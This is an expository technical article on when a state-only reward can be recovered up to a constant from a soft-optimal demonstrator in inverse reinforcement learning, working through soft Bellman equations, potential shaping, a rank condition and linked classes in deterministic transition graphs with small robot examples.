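# When a state-only reward can be recovered from a soft-optimal demonstrator in one environment

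## Soft-optimal demonstrators and why their rewards are ambiguous

Inverse reinforcement learning infers an agent's reward function from its behavior. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes the reward function, which scores each situation or action with a number, and an algorithm searches for behavior that collects as much reward as possible. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, motivate the inverse problem by noting that, for a task like driving, people find it easier to show good behavior than to write a formula for it. They also explain that the central difficulty is that many different rewards fit the same behavior, and some of them would produce quite different behavior in other environments.

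We can narrow the candidate rewards by assuming that the reward depends only on the agent's state, not on its action. This assumption leaves a single reward, up to a constant, in some environments, but many in others. The reasons lie in what can't be inferred about a reward from an agent's behavior.

The standard model of an environment is a Markov decision process. It has finite sets of states and actions, and a transition kernel T(s'|s,a) that gives the probability of moving to state s' after action a in state s. A reward function r(s,a) assigns a number to each state-action pair. A discount factor γ ∈ [0, 1) weights a reward t steps ahead by γ^t. A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state.

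The running example is a robot that is in one of two rooms, A or B, and has two buttons. The red button keeps the robot in its current room, and the green button moves it to the other. The robot earns 1 for each step it starts in room B and 0 for each step it starts in room A. This reward is state-only because it doesn't depend on which button the robot presses. The discount factor γ is 0.9.

### The demonstrator

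A robot that simply maximized discounted reward would always press green in A and red in B, and an observer would learn very little about its reward. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) point out in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that a constant reward would explain such behavior, because it makes every action optimal. So would a reward that gives 1 for the observed action in each state and 0 for any other.

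Most recent theory therefore works with a demonstrator that is somewhat random. A soft-optimal demonstrator maximizes discounted reward plus an entropy bonus. At each step, the bonus is λ times the entropy of the action probabilities, −Σ π(a|s) log π(a|s), which is largest when all actions are equally likely. The parameter λ > 0 sets the weight on this entropy. Gleave and Toyer explain that the model is appealing for human demonstrators because it treats their suboptimal actions as random mistakes, so no demonstration is impossible under it. Economists derived the same choice probabilities from an agent that receives a private random shock to the payoff of each action and then picks the best action. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that when the shocks follow a suitable Gumbel distribution, the two models cannot be distinguished from any record of states and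 actions.

Two equations, the soft Bellman equations, describe how a soft-optimal demonstrator evaluates its options:

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ_s' T(s'|s,a) V(s')

V(s) = λ log Σ_a exp(Q(s,a)/λ)

The soft value V(s) is the best discounted total of reward and entropy bonus obtainable from state s. Q(s,a) is the reward for taking action a in state s plus the discounted soft value of the next state. The second equation is a smoothed maximum, which is close to the largest Q value when λ is small. Kang shows that the equations have exactly one solution. Substituting two different guesses for Q into the right-hand sides shrinks the largest gap between them to at most γ times its size, so repeated substitution converges to a single solution.

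The resulting policy is

π(a|s) = exp((Q(s,a) − V(s))/λ).

A soft-optimal demonstrator gives every action positive probability, and these probabilities carry more information than the best action alone. For two actions a and b in the same state, λ log(π(a|s)/π(b|s)) equals Q(s,a) − Q(s,b), so the policy shows how much better one action is than another, but not how much of that difference comes from immediate reward and how much from the value of the next state.

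Let λ be 1 for the robot. Both rooms lead to the same two destinations, and the reward in B is 1 higher than in A, so V(B) − V(A) = 1. The robot therefore heads for B from either room with probability e^0.9/(1 + e^0.9), or about 0.711. Solving V(A) = 0.9 V(A) + log(1 + e^0.9) gives V(A) ≈ 12.41 and V(B) ≈ 13.41.

### One free number per state

An observer who watches for long enough can estimate the policy by counting how often each action follows each state, and the transition kernel by counting where each action leads. Since a soft-optimal demonstrator tries every action, both estimates converge as long as every state can reach every other. Cao and colleagues use this to separate the statistical problem from the logical one. In their idealized question the observer knows π, T, γ and λ exactly, and only the reward is unknown. Whatever ambiguity remains is then no fault of the data. (λ has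 to be on the known list, because multiplying the reward and λ by the same positive number leaves the policy as it was.)

Their Theorem 1 answers the question for rewards that may depend on the action. Take any policy that gives every action positive probability, and any function v that assigns a number to each state. Exactly one reward makes that policy soft-optimal with soft value v:

f(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) − γ Σ_s' T(s'|s,a) v(s') + v(s).

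Solving the policy equation for the reward, with v in place of V, gives this formula, so no other reward can have π as its soft-optimal policy and v as its soft value. To check that f does, we first note that f(s,a) plus the discounted expectation of v equals λ log π(a|s) + v(s). When we substitute this for Q(s,a) in the second soft Bellman equation, the sum becomes exp(v(s)/λ) times the sum of the action probabilities, which is 1, so the right-hand side equals v(s). Thus v solves the equations for the reward f. Since they have only one solution, v is the soft value, and the policy equation then gives π.

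The theorem places no restriction on v. If v is zero everywhere, the formula becomes f(s,a) = λ log π(a|s), which is the reward of an agent whose future value is the same whatever it does. For the robot, this reward compares with the true one as follows.

| Room | Button | Leads to | Probability | True reward | Reward with v = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | red | A | 0.289 | 0 | −1.241 |
| A | green | B | 0.711 | 0 | −0.341 |
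| B | red | B | 0.711 | 1 | −0.341 |
| B | green | A | 0.289 | 1 | −1.241 |

The reward in the last column favors pressing green in A and red in B, with no bonus for being in room B itself. A robot with this reward behaves exactly like the robot that is rewarded for being in B.

With n states and k actions, a reward consists of nk numbers. The action probabilities in each state sum to 1, so the policy gives only n(k − 1) independent constraints on the reward. This leaves n numbers undetermined, one per state, which Cao and colleagues identify with the values v(s). The robot's reward has four entries and its policy gives two constraints, so two numbers remain undetermined.

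This freedom is known as potential shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) studied in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. Potential shaping adds γΦ(s') − Φ(s) to the reward for a move from s to s', where Φ is any function of the state. The added terms cancel along a run because the agent loses on leaving a state what it gained on entering it, so the optimal policy stays the same. If two rewards from Theorem 1 use the functions v and u, and d = v − u, then they differ by d(s) − γ E[d(s')], which is the expected shaping term for the potential Φ = −d. Two rewards r(s,a) thus produce the same soft-optimal policy exactly when they differ by expected shaping, a result that Kang traces to econometric work by Magnac and Thesmar (2002). *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) extends the result to infinite state and action spaces with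 a finite horizon, where the reward also stays unknown in any region the demonstrator visits with probability zero.

Cao and colleagues remark that, when the transitions are fixed, shaping potentials do not describe all the rewards that produce a given policy. This is true for an ordinary maximizer, whose choices also fit many other rewards, and for rewards that depend on the next state, because only their average over next states affects behavior. But for a soft-optimal demonstrator and a reward r(s,a), the subtraction above shows that rewards producing the same policy differ only by expected shaping.

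### Reuse under new transitions

This ambiguity doesn't matter if the only aim is to imitate the demonstrator where it already acts, since every reward in the family gives the same policy. Cao and colleagues, however, want to predict what agents will do after their circumstances change, an aim they connect to the Lucas critique in economics. Such predictions require the rewards the agents actually face, and a pattern that only fits past choices may mislead.

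The formula in Theorem 1 shows where the trouble comes from. It contains an average of v over next states, and that average uses the old transition kernel. Suppose the kernel changes from T to T', and let d now be the difference between the observer's v and the true soft value V. In the old environment the observer's reward is the true one plus d(s) − γ E_T[d(s')]. To be harmless in the new environment, the addition would have to be d(s) − γ E_T'[d(s')]. So the observer's reward acts there like the true reward plus an error of

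γ (E_T'[d(s')] − E_T[d(s')]),

which in general differs from one action to another. The error vanishes if d is constant.

Suppose someone rewires the robot so that red now moves it and green keeps it in place. A robot with the true reward adapts and still heads for B with probability 0.711 at every step. With the v = 0 reward, it still presses green in A and red in B with probability 0.711, but those buttons now lead to A. It therefore spends about 29 percent of its time in B, compared with 71 percent under the true reward. Here d falls by 1 from A to B, so the error adds 1.8 to the advantage of going to A, while the true advantage of going to B is 0.9.

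Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) state in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that, in general, demonstrations in one environment determine the reward only up to a set of directions specific to that environment, and that the recovered reward transfers only to environments that overlap enough with the first in what demonstrations can reveal about the reward. The paper's method is to collect demonstrations under several transition kernels, choosing the informative ones. Two sufficiently different kernels can be enough, as Cao and colleagues also prove, but a second environment is not always available.

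With one environment, the missing n numbers have to come from an assumption about the reward. Econometricians often take the reward of one designated action in each state as known. In the classic study of bus engines, that action is replacing the engine, whose cost the analyst can look up. Kang shows that fixing these rewards determines all the others. Assuming a state-only reward requires no such outside figure. All k entries for a state are then equal, which leaves n unknown numbers, and with two or more actions the policy supplies at least n facts.

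In the robot's case the assumption works. The reward for room A must come out the same for both buttons, and the formula then requires

log(0.289/0.711) = 0.9 (v(A) − v(B)).

The left side is −0.9, so v(B) − v(A) = 1, and room B gives the same equation. This rules out the false reward obtained from v = 0 and leaves one free number instead of two. Substituting v(A) = c and v(B) = c + 1 into the formula gives a reward of −1.241 + 0.1c in room A and −0.241 + 0.1c in room B. For any c, the reward is 1 higher in room B than in room A, as in the true reward.

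Fu, Luo and Levine designed adversarial inverse reinforcement learning in the hope that this happens more widely. Having enough equations does not guarantee it, because some may be redundant, as one of the robot's two was. It happens exactly when the transition kernel satisfies the following condition. If a function of the state has, from every state, the same expected value at the next step under every action, then that function is constant.

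### What a constant can change

A state-only reward is identified up to a constant if every state-only reward that fits the observed policy differs from the true one by some number c that is the same in all states. Observing the policy cannot identify the reward more precisely in this setting, because adding b to every reward raises every soft value by b/(1 − γ). The differences between actions do not change, and the policy depends only on those differences.

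The argument assumes that the run goes on forever. It also works if every run has the same fixed length, because then every policy collects the same extra total. It fails when the agent can influence how long the run lasts. *Extending Differential Temporal Difference Methods for Episodic Problems* (De Asis, Elsayed and He, 2026) explains that subtracting a large enough constant from every reward makes it best to finish as quickly as possible, while adding a large enough constant makes it best to put off the end.

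A third button that ends the run, with no further reward or penalty, shows the size of the effect. With the true rewards of 0 and 1, the soft Bellman equations give a probability of about four in a million that the robot presses this button at any given step. Subtracting 2 from both rewards, making them −2 and −1, raises the probability to about 47 percent. In the original two-button environment, the same subtraction does not change the robot's behavior.

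Potential shaping has the same weakness for the same reason. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, shows that shaping changes the total discounted reward of a run of N steps by γ^N Φ(s_N) − Φ(s_0). The agent can't affect Φ(s_0), but it can affect the first term through when and where the run ends. In Grześ's example, an agent chooses between two final states with rewards of 0 and 100. If their potentials are 1000 and 10 respectively, shaping makes the agent prefer the state with reward 0 for any γ above 10/99. Setting the potential to zero wherever a run ends removes the problem.

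De Asis and colleagues apply that repair to constants. Subtracting b from every reward is the same as shaping with the constant potential b/(1 − γ), so if the potential must be zero at the end, the adjustment to the final reward must be −b/(1 − γ) instead of −b. The larger adjustment accounts for the steps that would have followed if the run had continued. Equivalently, a terminal state is one the agent never leaves and where every reward is zero, and subtracting a constant is harmless only if it is subtracted from those rewards too.

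An exit can also remove the free constant. If the observer knows that ending the run is worth zero, they can compare the probability of pressing the third button with that of moving to room A and recover V(A) itself, not only a difference between values. The risk arises when an observer infers a reward in an environment without an exit, fixes the constant arbitrarily, and then uses the reward in an environment with one.

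## The exact condition for recovering a state-only reward

The condition on the transition kernel comes from comparing the probabilities of different actions in the same state. If the reward depends only on the state, the policy equation is

λ log π(a|s) = r(s) + γ Σ_s' T(s'|s,a) V(s') − V(s).

Only the middle term on the right depends on the action. We can therefore choose any action a₀ as a reference and subtract its equation from that of another action a. The reward r(s) and the soft value V(s) cancel, which leaves

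λ [log π(a|s) − log π(a₀|s)] = γ Σ_s' [T(s'|s,a) − T(s'|s,a₀)] V(s').

The observer knows everything in this equation except V. To write the equations for all states at once, let T(a) be the matrix whose row for state s lists the probabilities T(s'|s,a), and let Δ stand for the difference between an action and the reference action:

λ Δlog π(a) = γ ΔT(a) V, for every action a.

Cao and colleagues base their analysis of state-only rewards on this system. With n states and k actions, the system has n(k − 1) equations for the n unknown soft values.

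The cancellation depends on the state-only assumption, because rewards that differed between actions would remain in the equations. The reward that the robot collects at this step adds the same amount to the value of both buttons, and *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) explains that such a change leaves the policy unchanged. The reward for a room can therefore influence only choices that affect whether the robot will be there later, so information about that reward comes only from those choices.

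Conversely, any function v that solves the equations in place of V gives a state-only reward that fits the policy. Theorem 1 supplies the reward,

r_v(s) = λ log π(a|s) − γ Σ_s' T(s'|s,a) v(s') + v(s),

and the equations for v ensure that the right-hand side is the same for every action. Finding all the state-only rewards that fit is therefore the same task as solving the equations. A solution exists here because V is one, though there may be none when the true reward depends on the action.

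### A recovery in numbers

Suppose the robot has the same two rooms, with one button for "stay" and one for "move", but a different reward, which the observer does not know. The observer sees that it stays with probability 0.75 in room A and 0.25 in room B. As before, γ is 0.9 and λ is 1.

With "move" as the reference action, the equation for room A is

ln(0.75/0.25) = 0.9 [V(A) − V(B)],

so V(A) − V(B) = ln 3/0.9 ≈ 1.2207. The equation for room B has the opposite sign on both sides and gives the same answer. Nothing fixes the level of V, so we can set V(B) = 0 and V(A) = 1.2207 and compute the reward from the formula for r_v.

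| Room | Action | log π | Discounted value of next room | Value of this room | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | stay | −0.2877 | 1.0986 | 1.2207 | −0.1656 |
| A | move | −1.3863 | 0 | 1.2207 | −0.1656 |
| B | stay | −1.3863 | 0 | 0 | −1.3863 |
| B | move | −0.2877 | 1.0986 | 0 | −1.3863 |

The two actions agree on the reward in each room, and r(A) − r(B) ≈ 1.22.

The inferred reward difference depends on the discount factor. If γ were 0.5, the same behavior would imply a difference of about 2.20, because a less patient robot needs a larger difference to show the same preference. Rawat and Rust (2026) note in their survey *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that analysts often assume the discount factor is known in advance.

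### The theorem and its proof

In the two rooms, the equations determined V up to a constant. In general they may determine less. If v and V both solve them, the difference w = v − V satisfies ΔT(a) w = 0 for every action. In other words, the sum

Σ_s' T(s'|s,a) w(s')

is, from each state s, the same for every action. Such a w is an undetectable value change, since adding it to the soft values changes no comparison between actions. These functions make up the common kernel of the matrices ΔT(a), which we can call K. It always contains the constant functions, because the probabilities in each row of T(a) sum to 1 and each row of ΔT(a) therefore sums to 0. The choice of reference action makes no difference to K.

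When 0 < γ < 1 and some state-only reward fits the policy, the observer can recover the reward up to a constant if and only if K contains only constant functions (Cao et al., Corollary 3).

To prove the "if" part, suppose that K contains only constants. Every solution of the equations is then V + c for some number c. Substituting this into the formula for r_v adds c and subtracts γc. The resulting reward, r(s) + (1 − γ)c, differs from the true reward by the same amount in every state.

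For the "only if" part, suppose that K contains a function w that is not constant. Then V + w also solves the equations, and it gives the reward r + δ, where

δ(s) = w(s) − γ Σ_s' T(s'|s,a) w(s').

We need to show that δ is not constant. Let M be the largest value of w and m the smallest. In a state where w equals M, the average of w over next states is at most M, so δ is at least (1 − γ)M. In a state where w equals m, that average is at least m, so δ is at most (1 − γ)m. Since M is greater than m and γ is below 1, δ takes different values in these two states. The observer thus has two state-only rewards that fit the policy equally well and differ by more than a constant. (Cao and colleagues give a slightly longer version of this argument, whose last inequality contains the maximum of w where it should have the minimum.)

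Cao and colleagues also state the corollary for γ = 0, but the "if" part fails in that case. The right-hand side of the equations is then zero, so a demonstrator with a state-only reward takes every action with probability 1/k, whatever the reward is. It has already collected the reward for its current state and gives no weight to the reward for the next state. All n numbers therefore remain unknown, even in the two-room environment, where K contains only constants.

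A small positive γ is enough in theory to recover the reward, but it makes the reward hard to estimate from the robot's choices. In the two rooms, a reward difference of 1.22 makes the robot stay in the better room with probability 0.75 when γ is 0.9, but only about 0.503 when γ is 0.01. With the smaller γ, the observer would need to watch about 27,000 choices in that room before the standard error of the estimated probability fell to about 0.003, the difference between that probability and 0.5.

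Kang words the condition differently. In the lecture note, the observer can recover state-only rewards up to a constant if and only if constant functions are the only functions Φ for which

Φ(s) − γ Σ_s' T(s'|s,a) Φ(s')

depends on s alone. The first term never depends on the action. When γ is positive, the whole expression is therefore free of the action exactly when Φ is an undetectable value change, so the two versions agree. Kang assumes a positive discount factor, but this wording also gives the right answer at γ = 0, where every Φ passes the test. Kang describes the requirement as a completeness condition on the transition kernel. It demands more than that actions change the transition probabilities, because two different distributions over next states can give the same average to a function that is not constant.

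### How many numbers stay unknown

When K contains more than the constants, the fitting rewards form a set with the same dimension as K, and this dimension is the number of unknowns left in the reward. For 0 < γ < 1, this follows because the map from an undetectable value change w to a reward change δ is linear and only w = 0 gives δ = 0. If δ is zero everywhere, then w(s) equals γ times an average of w over next states. The largest absolute value of w is then at most γ times itself, which is possible only if w is zero.

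The state-only assumption thus reduces the number of unknowns from n to the dimension of K. This dimension ranges from 1, when only the usual constant is missing, to n, when all actions have the same effect and behavior carries no information about the reward.

The same count can be stated geometrically. A reward r(s,a) is a point in an nk-dimensional space. The state-only rewards form an n-dimensional subspace, the expected shaping terms form another, and the two overlap in a subspace with the dimension of K. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves a similar result for any class of rewards built linearly from given features, in a setting that can include safety constraints. The observer can recover the reward exactly if the class shares only the zero reward with the shaping terms and the terms that the constraints contribute. State-only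 rewards do not meet this requirement, because they always share the constants with the shaping terms. If we fix the reward of one state at zero and leave out the safety constraints, the requirement becomes the one in Corollary 3.

### What the agent can bring about

Each row of ΔT(a) describes how the next-state probabilities shift when the agent takes action a instead of the reference action. The policy shows how much the agent values that shift. An observer can add and subtract these shifts, including shifts available in different states, to work out the value of other shifts. K contains only constants exactly when these combinations include, for every pair of states, the shift that moves all the probability from one to the other. The observer can then compare the soft values of any two states. In a deterministic environment, this condition is a property of the transition graph.

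Behavior therefore reveals the value only of differences in outcome that the agent can bring about. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study a common case in which the agent cannot control some differences. They call a state variable exogenous if its next value depends only on its current value, not on the action or the other variables. Their examples include weather, customer demand and stock prices. They prove that when the state includes such a variable, no number of demonstrators in different environments is enough to recover a general reward up to a constant.

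Suppose that each state consists of the robot's room and the weather, which is sunny or rainy. Any function of the weather alone has the same expected value at the next step whichever button the robot presses. These functions form a two-dimensional part of K, so the observer cannot tell whether the robot prefers sun or rain. If today's weather helps to predict tomorrow's, they make up all of K. If each day's weather is an independent draw, K has a third dimension. For example, the reward could include a bonus for being in room A on sunny days and a penalty for being there on rainy days, with an average of zero. This has no effect on behavior, because the robot must choose its next room before it knows anything about the next day's weather.

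Whether this ignorance matters depends on what the observer wants to predict. A mistaken reward for sunshine does no harm in a new environment where the robot still cannot influence the weather, but it could lead to very different behavior in one where the robot can. Rolland and colleagues find a harmless case in a simulated grid with 400 states, where a random wind pushes the agent one step in addition to its own move. Their method does not recover the true reward from four demonstrators, each under a different distribution of winds, but the reward it finds still produces the optimal policy under a new distribution.

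In a continuous example, partial control reveals part of the reward. Cao and colleagues consider a state that is a single number and a reward that is quadratic. The next state is normally distributed, with a mean and standard deviation that are linear in the current state and the action. They conclude that at most one state-only reward fits the policy. Apart from the usual constant, this is correct when the action affects the mean. If the action affects only the standard deviation, the expected next state is the same for every action, so w(s) = s is an undetectable value change. The policy then determines how strongly the agent dislikes variation, but not the linear term of the reward.

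### Checking the condition

Rolland and colleagues give a test that a computer can run when the environment is finite and its transition kernel is known. They stack the matrices ΔT(a) for all actions other than the reference action into one matrix and compute its rank, the number of linearly independent rows. The dimension of K is n minus this rank, so K contains only constants exactly when the rank is n − 1. In the two-room example, n is 2 and the stacked matrix has the rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1), so its rank is 1 and the condition holds.

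Rolland and colleagues derive this rank condition for a different problem. Two demonstrators act in the same environment and have the same reward, which may depend on the action, but they use different discount factors γ₁ and γ₂. Let d₁ and d₂ be the observer's errors in the two soft values. Since both demonstrators share one reward, the errors must satisfy

d₁ − d₂ = T(a)(γ₁d₁ − γ₂d₂)

for every action a. The left side does not depend on the action, so γ₁d₁ − γ₂d₂ must be an undetectable value change. If K contains only constants, d₁ − d₂ is constant too, and hence so are both errors. Rolland and colleagues point out that this is the condition of Corollary 3. An environment that allows an observer to recover a state-only reward from one demonstrator is therefore one that allows the recovery of any reward from two demonstrators with different patience.

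A grid of 100 squares with four directions of movement passes their test. The agent moves in the chosen direction with probability 1 − α and to a random neighboring square otherwise, and a move off the edge leaves it where it is. The random part of the motion is the same for every action, so it cancels when we subtract the matrices. The noise therefore multiplies ΔT(a) by 1 − α and, if α is below 1, leaves K unchanged.

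The test is less reliable when the observer has to estimate the transition kernel, because small errors can give the estimated matrix rank n − 1 when the true matrix has lower rank. Rolland and colleagues therefore replace the rank test for two demonstrators with a margin that the estimated matrix must exceed. The same reasoning gives a margin for one demonstrator in terms of singular values, which measure how much a matrix stretches or shrinks vectors. The constant functions always make one singular value zero, so the condition uses the second-smallest. If each estimated T(a) is within ε of the true matrix in the spectral norm, and the second-smallest singular value of the stacked estimate exceeds 2ε√(k − 1), then the true K contains only constants.

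The second-smallest singular value, σ, also determines how much errors in the estimated policy can affect the soft values. When the transition kernel is known, an error of size e in the log-probability differences can produce an error of up to λe/(γσ) in the soft values, apart from their constant. Cao and colleagues likewise note that, when recovering rewards from two environments, the system of equations should be well conditioned, meaning that its largest singular value is not too many times the second-smallest. If σ is small, an environment can satisfy Corollary 3 and still require a very large record of behavior.

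### Rewards on arrival

Some models attach a reward to the state that the agent enters, not to the one in which it acts. The agent receives g(s') when it arrives in s'. Its expected reward Σ_s' T(s'|s,a) g(s') then depends on the action, so the derivation above does not apply directly. Potential shaping turns this reward into a state-only one. With the potential Φ = −g/γ, the shaped reward is

g(s') + γΦ(s') − Φ(s) = g(s') − g(s') + g(s)/γ = g(s)/γ.

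For 0 < γ < 1, an agent that receives g(s') on arrival therefore behaves exactly like one that receives g(s)/γ for being in the state. The factor 1/γ offsets the extra discounting because the second agent collects its reward one step later. An arrival reward g fits the observed policy exactly when the state-only reward g/γ does, so the observer can recover g up to a constant under the same condition on K.

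In the two-room example, the arrival reward that explains the robot's behavior is 0.9 × 1.2207 ≈ 1.10 higher for room A than for room B. This difference is ln 3, the log ratio of the two choice probabilities. Under this reward, the rooms have equal soft values because both lead to the same two destinations, so the immediate reward accounts for the whole preference.

The two kinds of reward do differ at γ = 0. An agent with an arrival reward still cares where it goes next, and the difference between two actions becomes

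λ Δlog π(a) = ΔT(a) g.

The policy then determines g up to an undetectable value change, so the condition on K is necessary and sufficient for arrival rewards at γ = 0 as well.

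## Linked states: the condition on a deterministic transition graph

An environment is deterministic if taking the same action in the same state always leads to the same next state. We can draw such an environment as a graph, with an arrow from each state to every state that a single action can lead to from there. The arrows alone determine whether K, the set of undetectable value changes, contains only constants.

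Let τ(s,a) be the state that follows action a in state s. The expected value of a function w at the next step is then w(τ(s,a)), so w is an undetectable value change exactly when it has equal values at all the successors of each state. Suppose that the robot can go from the hall to the kitchen or the office, and from the kitchen to the office or the garage. Then w must be equal in the kitchen and the office because both follow the hall, and equal in the office and the garage because both follow the kitchen. It must therefore also be equal in the kitchen and the garage, although no room leads directly to both.

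### Linked states and linked classes

Two states are 1-step linked if both are successors of the same state. They are linked if a chain of one or more 1-step links connects them. A linked class consists of a state and all states linked to it, and an environment is decomposable if all its states form one linked class.

The condition comes from *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017), which defines two states as 1-step linked if some state can reach both with positive probability in one time step. The definition doesn't mention actions, so it is unclear whether the same action must be able to reach both states. Requiring the same action cannot be the intended reading for a deterministic environment, where each action from a given state leads to only one next state. No two different states would be linked, so no deterministic environment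 with two or more states would be decomposable.

Cao and colleagues define s₁ and s₁' as 1-step linked if there are a state s₀ and actions a and a' such that T(s₁|s₀,a) > 0 and T(s₁'|s₀,a') > 0. Gleave and Toyer use the same condition and extend it to longer chains, where two states are (n+1)-step linked if they are n-step linked, or if one of them is n-step linked to a state that is 1-step linked to the other. Both definitions allow a and a' to be the same action. This matters only when transitions are random, because a deterministic action from a given state leads to a single next state and so can link that state only to itself.

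Cao and colleagues add that fixing a' as a reference action does not change the linked classes. Every successor of s₀ is then linked to the one that the reference action reaches, and through it to all the others. Subtracting a reference action in ΔT(a) works the same way.

Under these definitions, a state that no transition enters is not linked to any state, including itself. Gleave and Toyer therefore note that every state in a decomposable environment is the successor of some state. Kang defines links only between states that have a predecessor, and so must separately require that every state has one. We treat each state without a predecessor as its own linked class so that the counts below are correct.

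### Why the linked classes decide what is recoverable

In a deterministic environment, w is an undetectable value change if and only if it is constant on each linked class.

To prove this, suppose first that w is an undetectable value change and that u and v are 1-step linked. Then there are a state s and actions a and b with τ(s,a) = u and τ(s,b) = v. Since w has the same value at every successor of s, w(u) = w(v). Any two states in the class are joined by a chain of such links, so w is constant on the whole class.

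Conversely, suppose w is constant on each linked class. The successors of any state s are 1-step linked to one another, so they lie in one class. Therefore w(τ(s,a)) is the same for every action a.

If there are m linked classes, we can choose the value of w on each class freely, so K has dimension m. For 0 < γ < 1, the state-only assumption therefore leaves exactly m unknown numbers in the reward, one per linked class. The observer can recover the reward up to a constant if and only if m = 1, meaning that the environment is decomposable. Cao and colleagues prove this equivalence as Corollary 4, which also covers some environments with random transitions. Gleave and Toyer prove the "if" part for deterministic transitions by induction on the length of the chain.

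We can also write down the rewards that fit. Let C(s) be the linked class that contains s, and let N(s) be the class that contains all the successors of s. If w has the value c(C) on class C, the corresponding change in the reward is

δ(s) = c(C(s)) − γ c(N(s)).

The change at a state thus depends only on the state's class and the class it leads to. If two states match in both, the observer can tell how much their rewards differ, even in an environment that is not decomposable. Otherwise, some choice of the numbers c changes their rewards by different amounts, so the observer cannot determine the difference.

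### The same condition without links

Cao and colleagues also give an equivalent condition that does not mention links. Consider a nonempty set S₁ of states for which there is a set S₀ such that

- every transition into S₁ starts in S₀, and
- every transition from S₀ ends in S₁.

The environment is decomposable exactly when the only such S₁ is the set of all states.

The agent is in S₁ at a given step if and only if it was in S₀ one step earlier. Its current state therefore determines whether it will be in S₁ next, whatever action it takes. As a result, it never chooses between a state in S₁ and one outside it.

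The two conditions agree because the sets S₁ that qualify are the linked classes and their unions. Take a set S₁ that qualifies, a state u in it, and a state v that is 1-step linked to u through a common predecessor s. Since s leads into S₁, it belongs to S₀, so all its successors are in S₁, including v. Any S₁ that qualifies must then contain the whole linked class of each of its members. In the other direction, every linked class qualifies, with S₀ as the set of states whose successors lie in it. (For a state that no transition enters, S₀ is the empty set.)

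When a smaller S₁ qualifies, Cao and colleagues construct a false reward. They add c to the reward of states only in S₀, subtract c/γ from the reward of states only in S₁, and add c − c/γ to the reward of states in both. This is the formula for δ with w equal to −c/γ on S₁ and zero elsewhere. The agent receives the correction for S₁, whether positive or negative, one step early, when it can no longer avoid entering S₁.

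Cao and colleagues consider "decomposable" an unfortunate name, and this condition shows why, since a decomposable environment is one that cannot be split in this way. Fu and colleagues were referring to splitting a sum of a function of the current state and a function of the next state. In a decomposable environment, such a sum splits into its two parts in only one way, apart from a constant, because if f(s) + g(s') is zero for every possible transition from s to s', then f and g are both constant.

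### A test on the graph

The condition is easy to check with a bipartite graph. Each state appears once on the left, as a predecessor, and once on the right, as a successor. An edge joins the left copy of s to the right copy of s' whenever some action leads from s to s'. The environment is decomposable if and only if this graph is connected.

A path between two right copies alternates between the sides, and each left copy on it is a common predecessor of the right copies just before and after it. The path is therefore a chain of 1-step links. Every state has a successor, so every left copy has at least one line, and every connected piece contains a right copy. The number of connected pieces therefore equals the number of linked classes.

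On a computer, we can leave out the left copies and merge successors directly using a union-find structure. It stores separate sets, and can find the set containing a given state or merge two sets in nearly constant time.

1. Put each state in a set of its own.
2. For each state s, find the successor τ(s,a₀) under the reference action.
3. For every other action a, merge the set that contains τ(s,a) with the set that contains τ(s,a₀), unless they are already the same set.
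4. Count the sets that remain. Each is a linked class.

Suppose the robot moves between five rooms with its red and green buttons. The table lists where each button leads and which sets exist after the algorithm processes each room.

| Room | Red leads to | Green leads to | Sets after this room |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | {1}, {2, 3}, {4}, {5} |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | {1}, {2, 3, 4}, {5} |
| 3 | 1 | 5 | {1, 5}, {2, 3, 4} |
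| 4 | 5 | 2 | {1, 2, 3, 4, 5} |
| 5 | 1 | 4 | {1, 2, 3, 4, 5} |

One set remains, so the environment is decomposable. Four merges joined different sets, and each of these adds one independent row to the stacked matrix of Rolland and colleagues, so its rank is also four. The graph version needs at most n(k − 1) merges and no matrix arithmetic. An observer who knows that the environment is deterministic can draw the graph after seeing each action once in each state.

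Room 5 changed nothing in the table, but its equation provides a check. The policy in each room gives the difference between the soft values of the two rooms that the buttons lead to. The differences from rooms 1 to 4 add up to V(1) − V(4), which is also the difference that room 5 gives. No state-only reward can therefore fit the robot's behavior unless the log-odds of red against green in room 5 equal the sum of the log-odds in the other four rooms. Every merge whose two states are already in the same set provides a check of this kind.

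The condition also requires the environment to offer enough choices. Merging n states into a single set takes n − 1 reductions in the number of sets, and a state with d different successors can contribute at most d − 1 of them. With only two actions, at most one state can therefore have both actions lead to the same successor. Kang remarks that deterministic systems with little branching routinely fail the condition.

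### How it differs from ordinary connectivity

A graph is strongly connected if the agent can get from any state to any other by following the arrows. The observer relies on this property only to estimate the policy and the transition kernel from one long run. Decomposability depends instead on which states the agent can choose between.

A strongly connected environment can therefore fail the test. In the five-room example, this happens if green leads from room 4 to room 1 and from room 5 back to room 5, with the other transitions unchanged. The robot can still get from any room to any other, because it can follow the loop 1, 2, 4, 5, 1 and can go from room 1 to room 3 and back. In every room, the two buttons still lead to different rooms. But in rooms 4 and 5 they now lead only to rooms 1 and 5, as they already do in room 3, so two linked classes remain, {1, 5} and {2, 3, 4}.

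With γ = 0.9, we can raise the soft values of rooms 1 and 5 by 1 without affecting any choice. The rewards then change as follows.

| Room | Its class | Class it leads to | Change in reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | {1, 5} | {2, 3, 4} | +1 |
| 2 | {2, 3, 4} | {2, 3, 4} | 0 |
| 3 | {2, 3, 4} | {1, 5} | −0.9 |
| 4 | {2, 3, 4} | {1, 5} | −0.9 |
| 5 | {1, 5} | {1, 5} | +0.1 |

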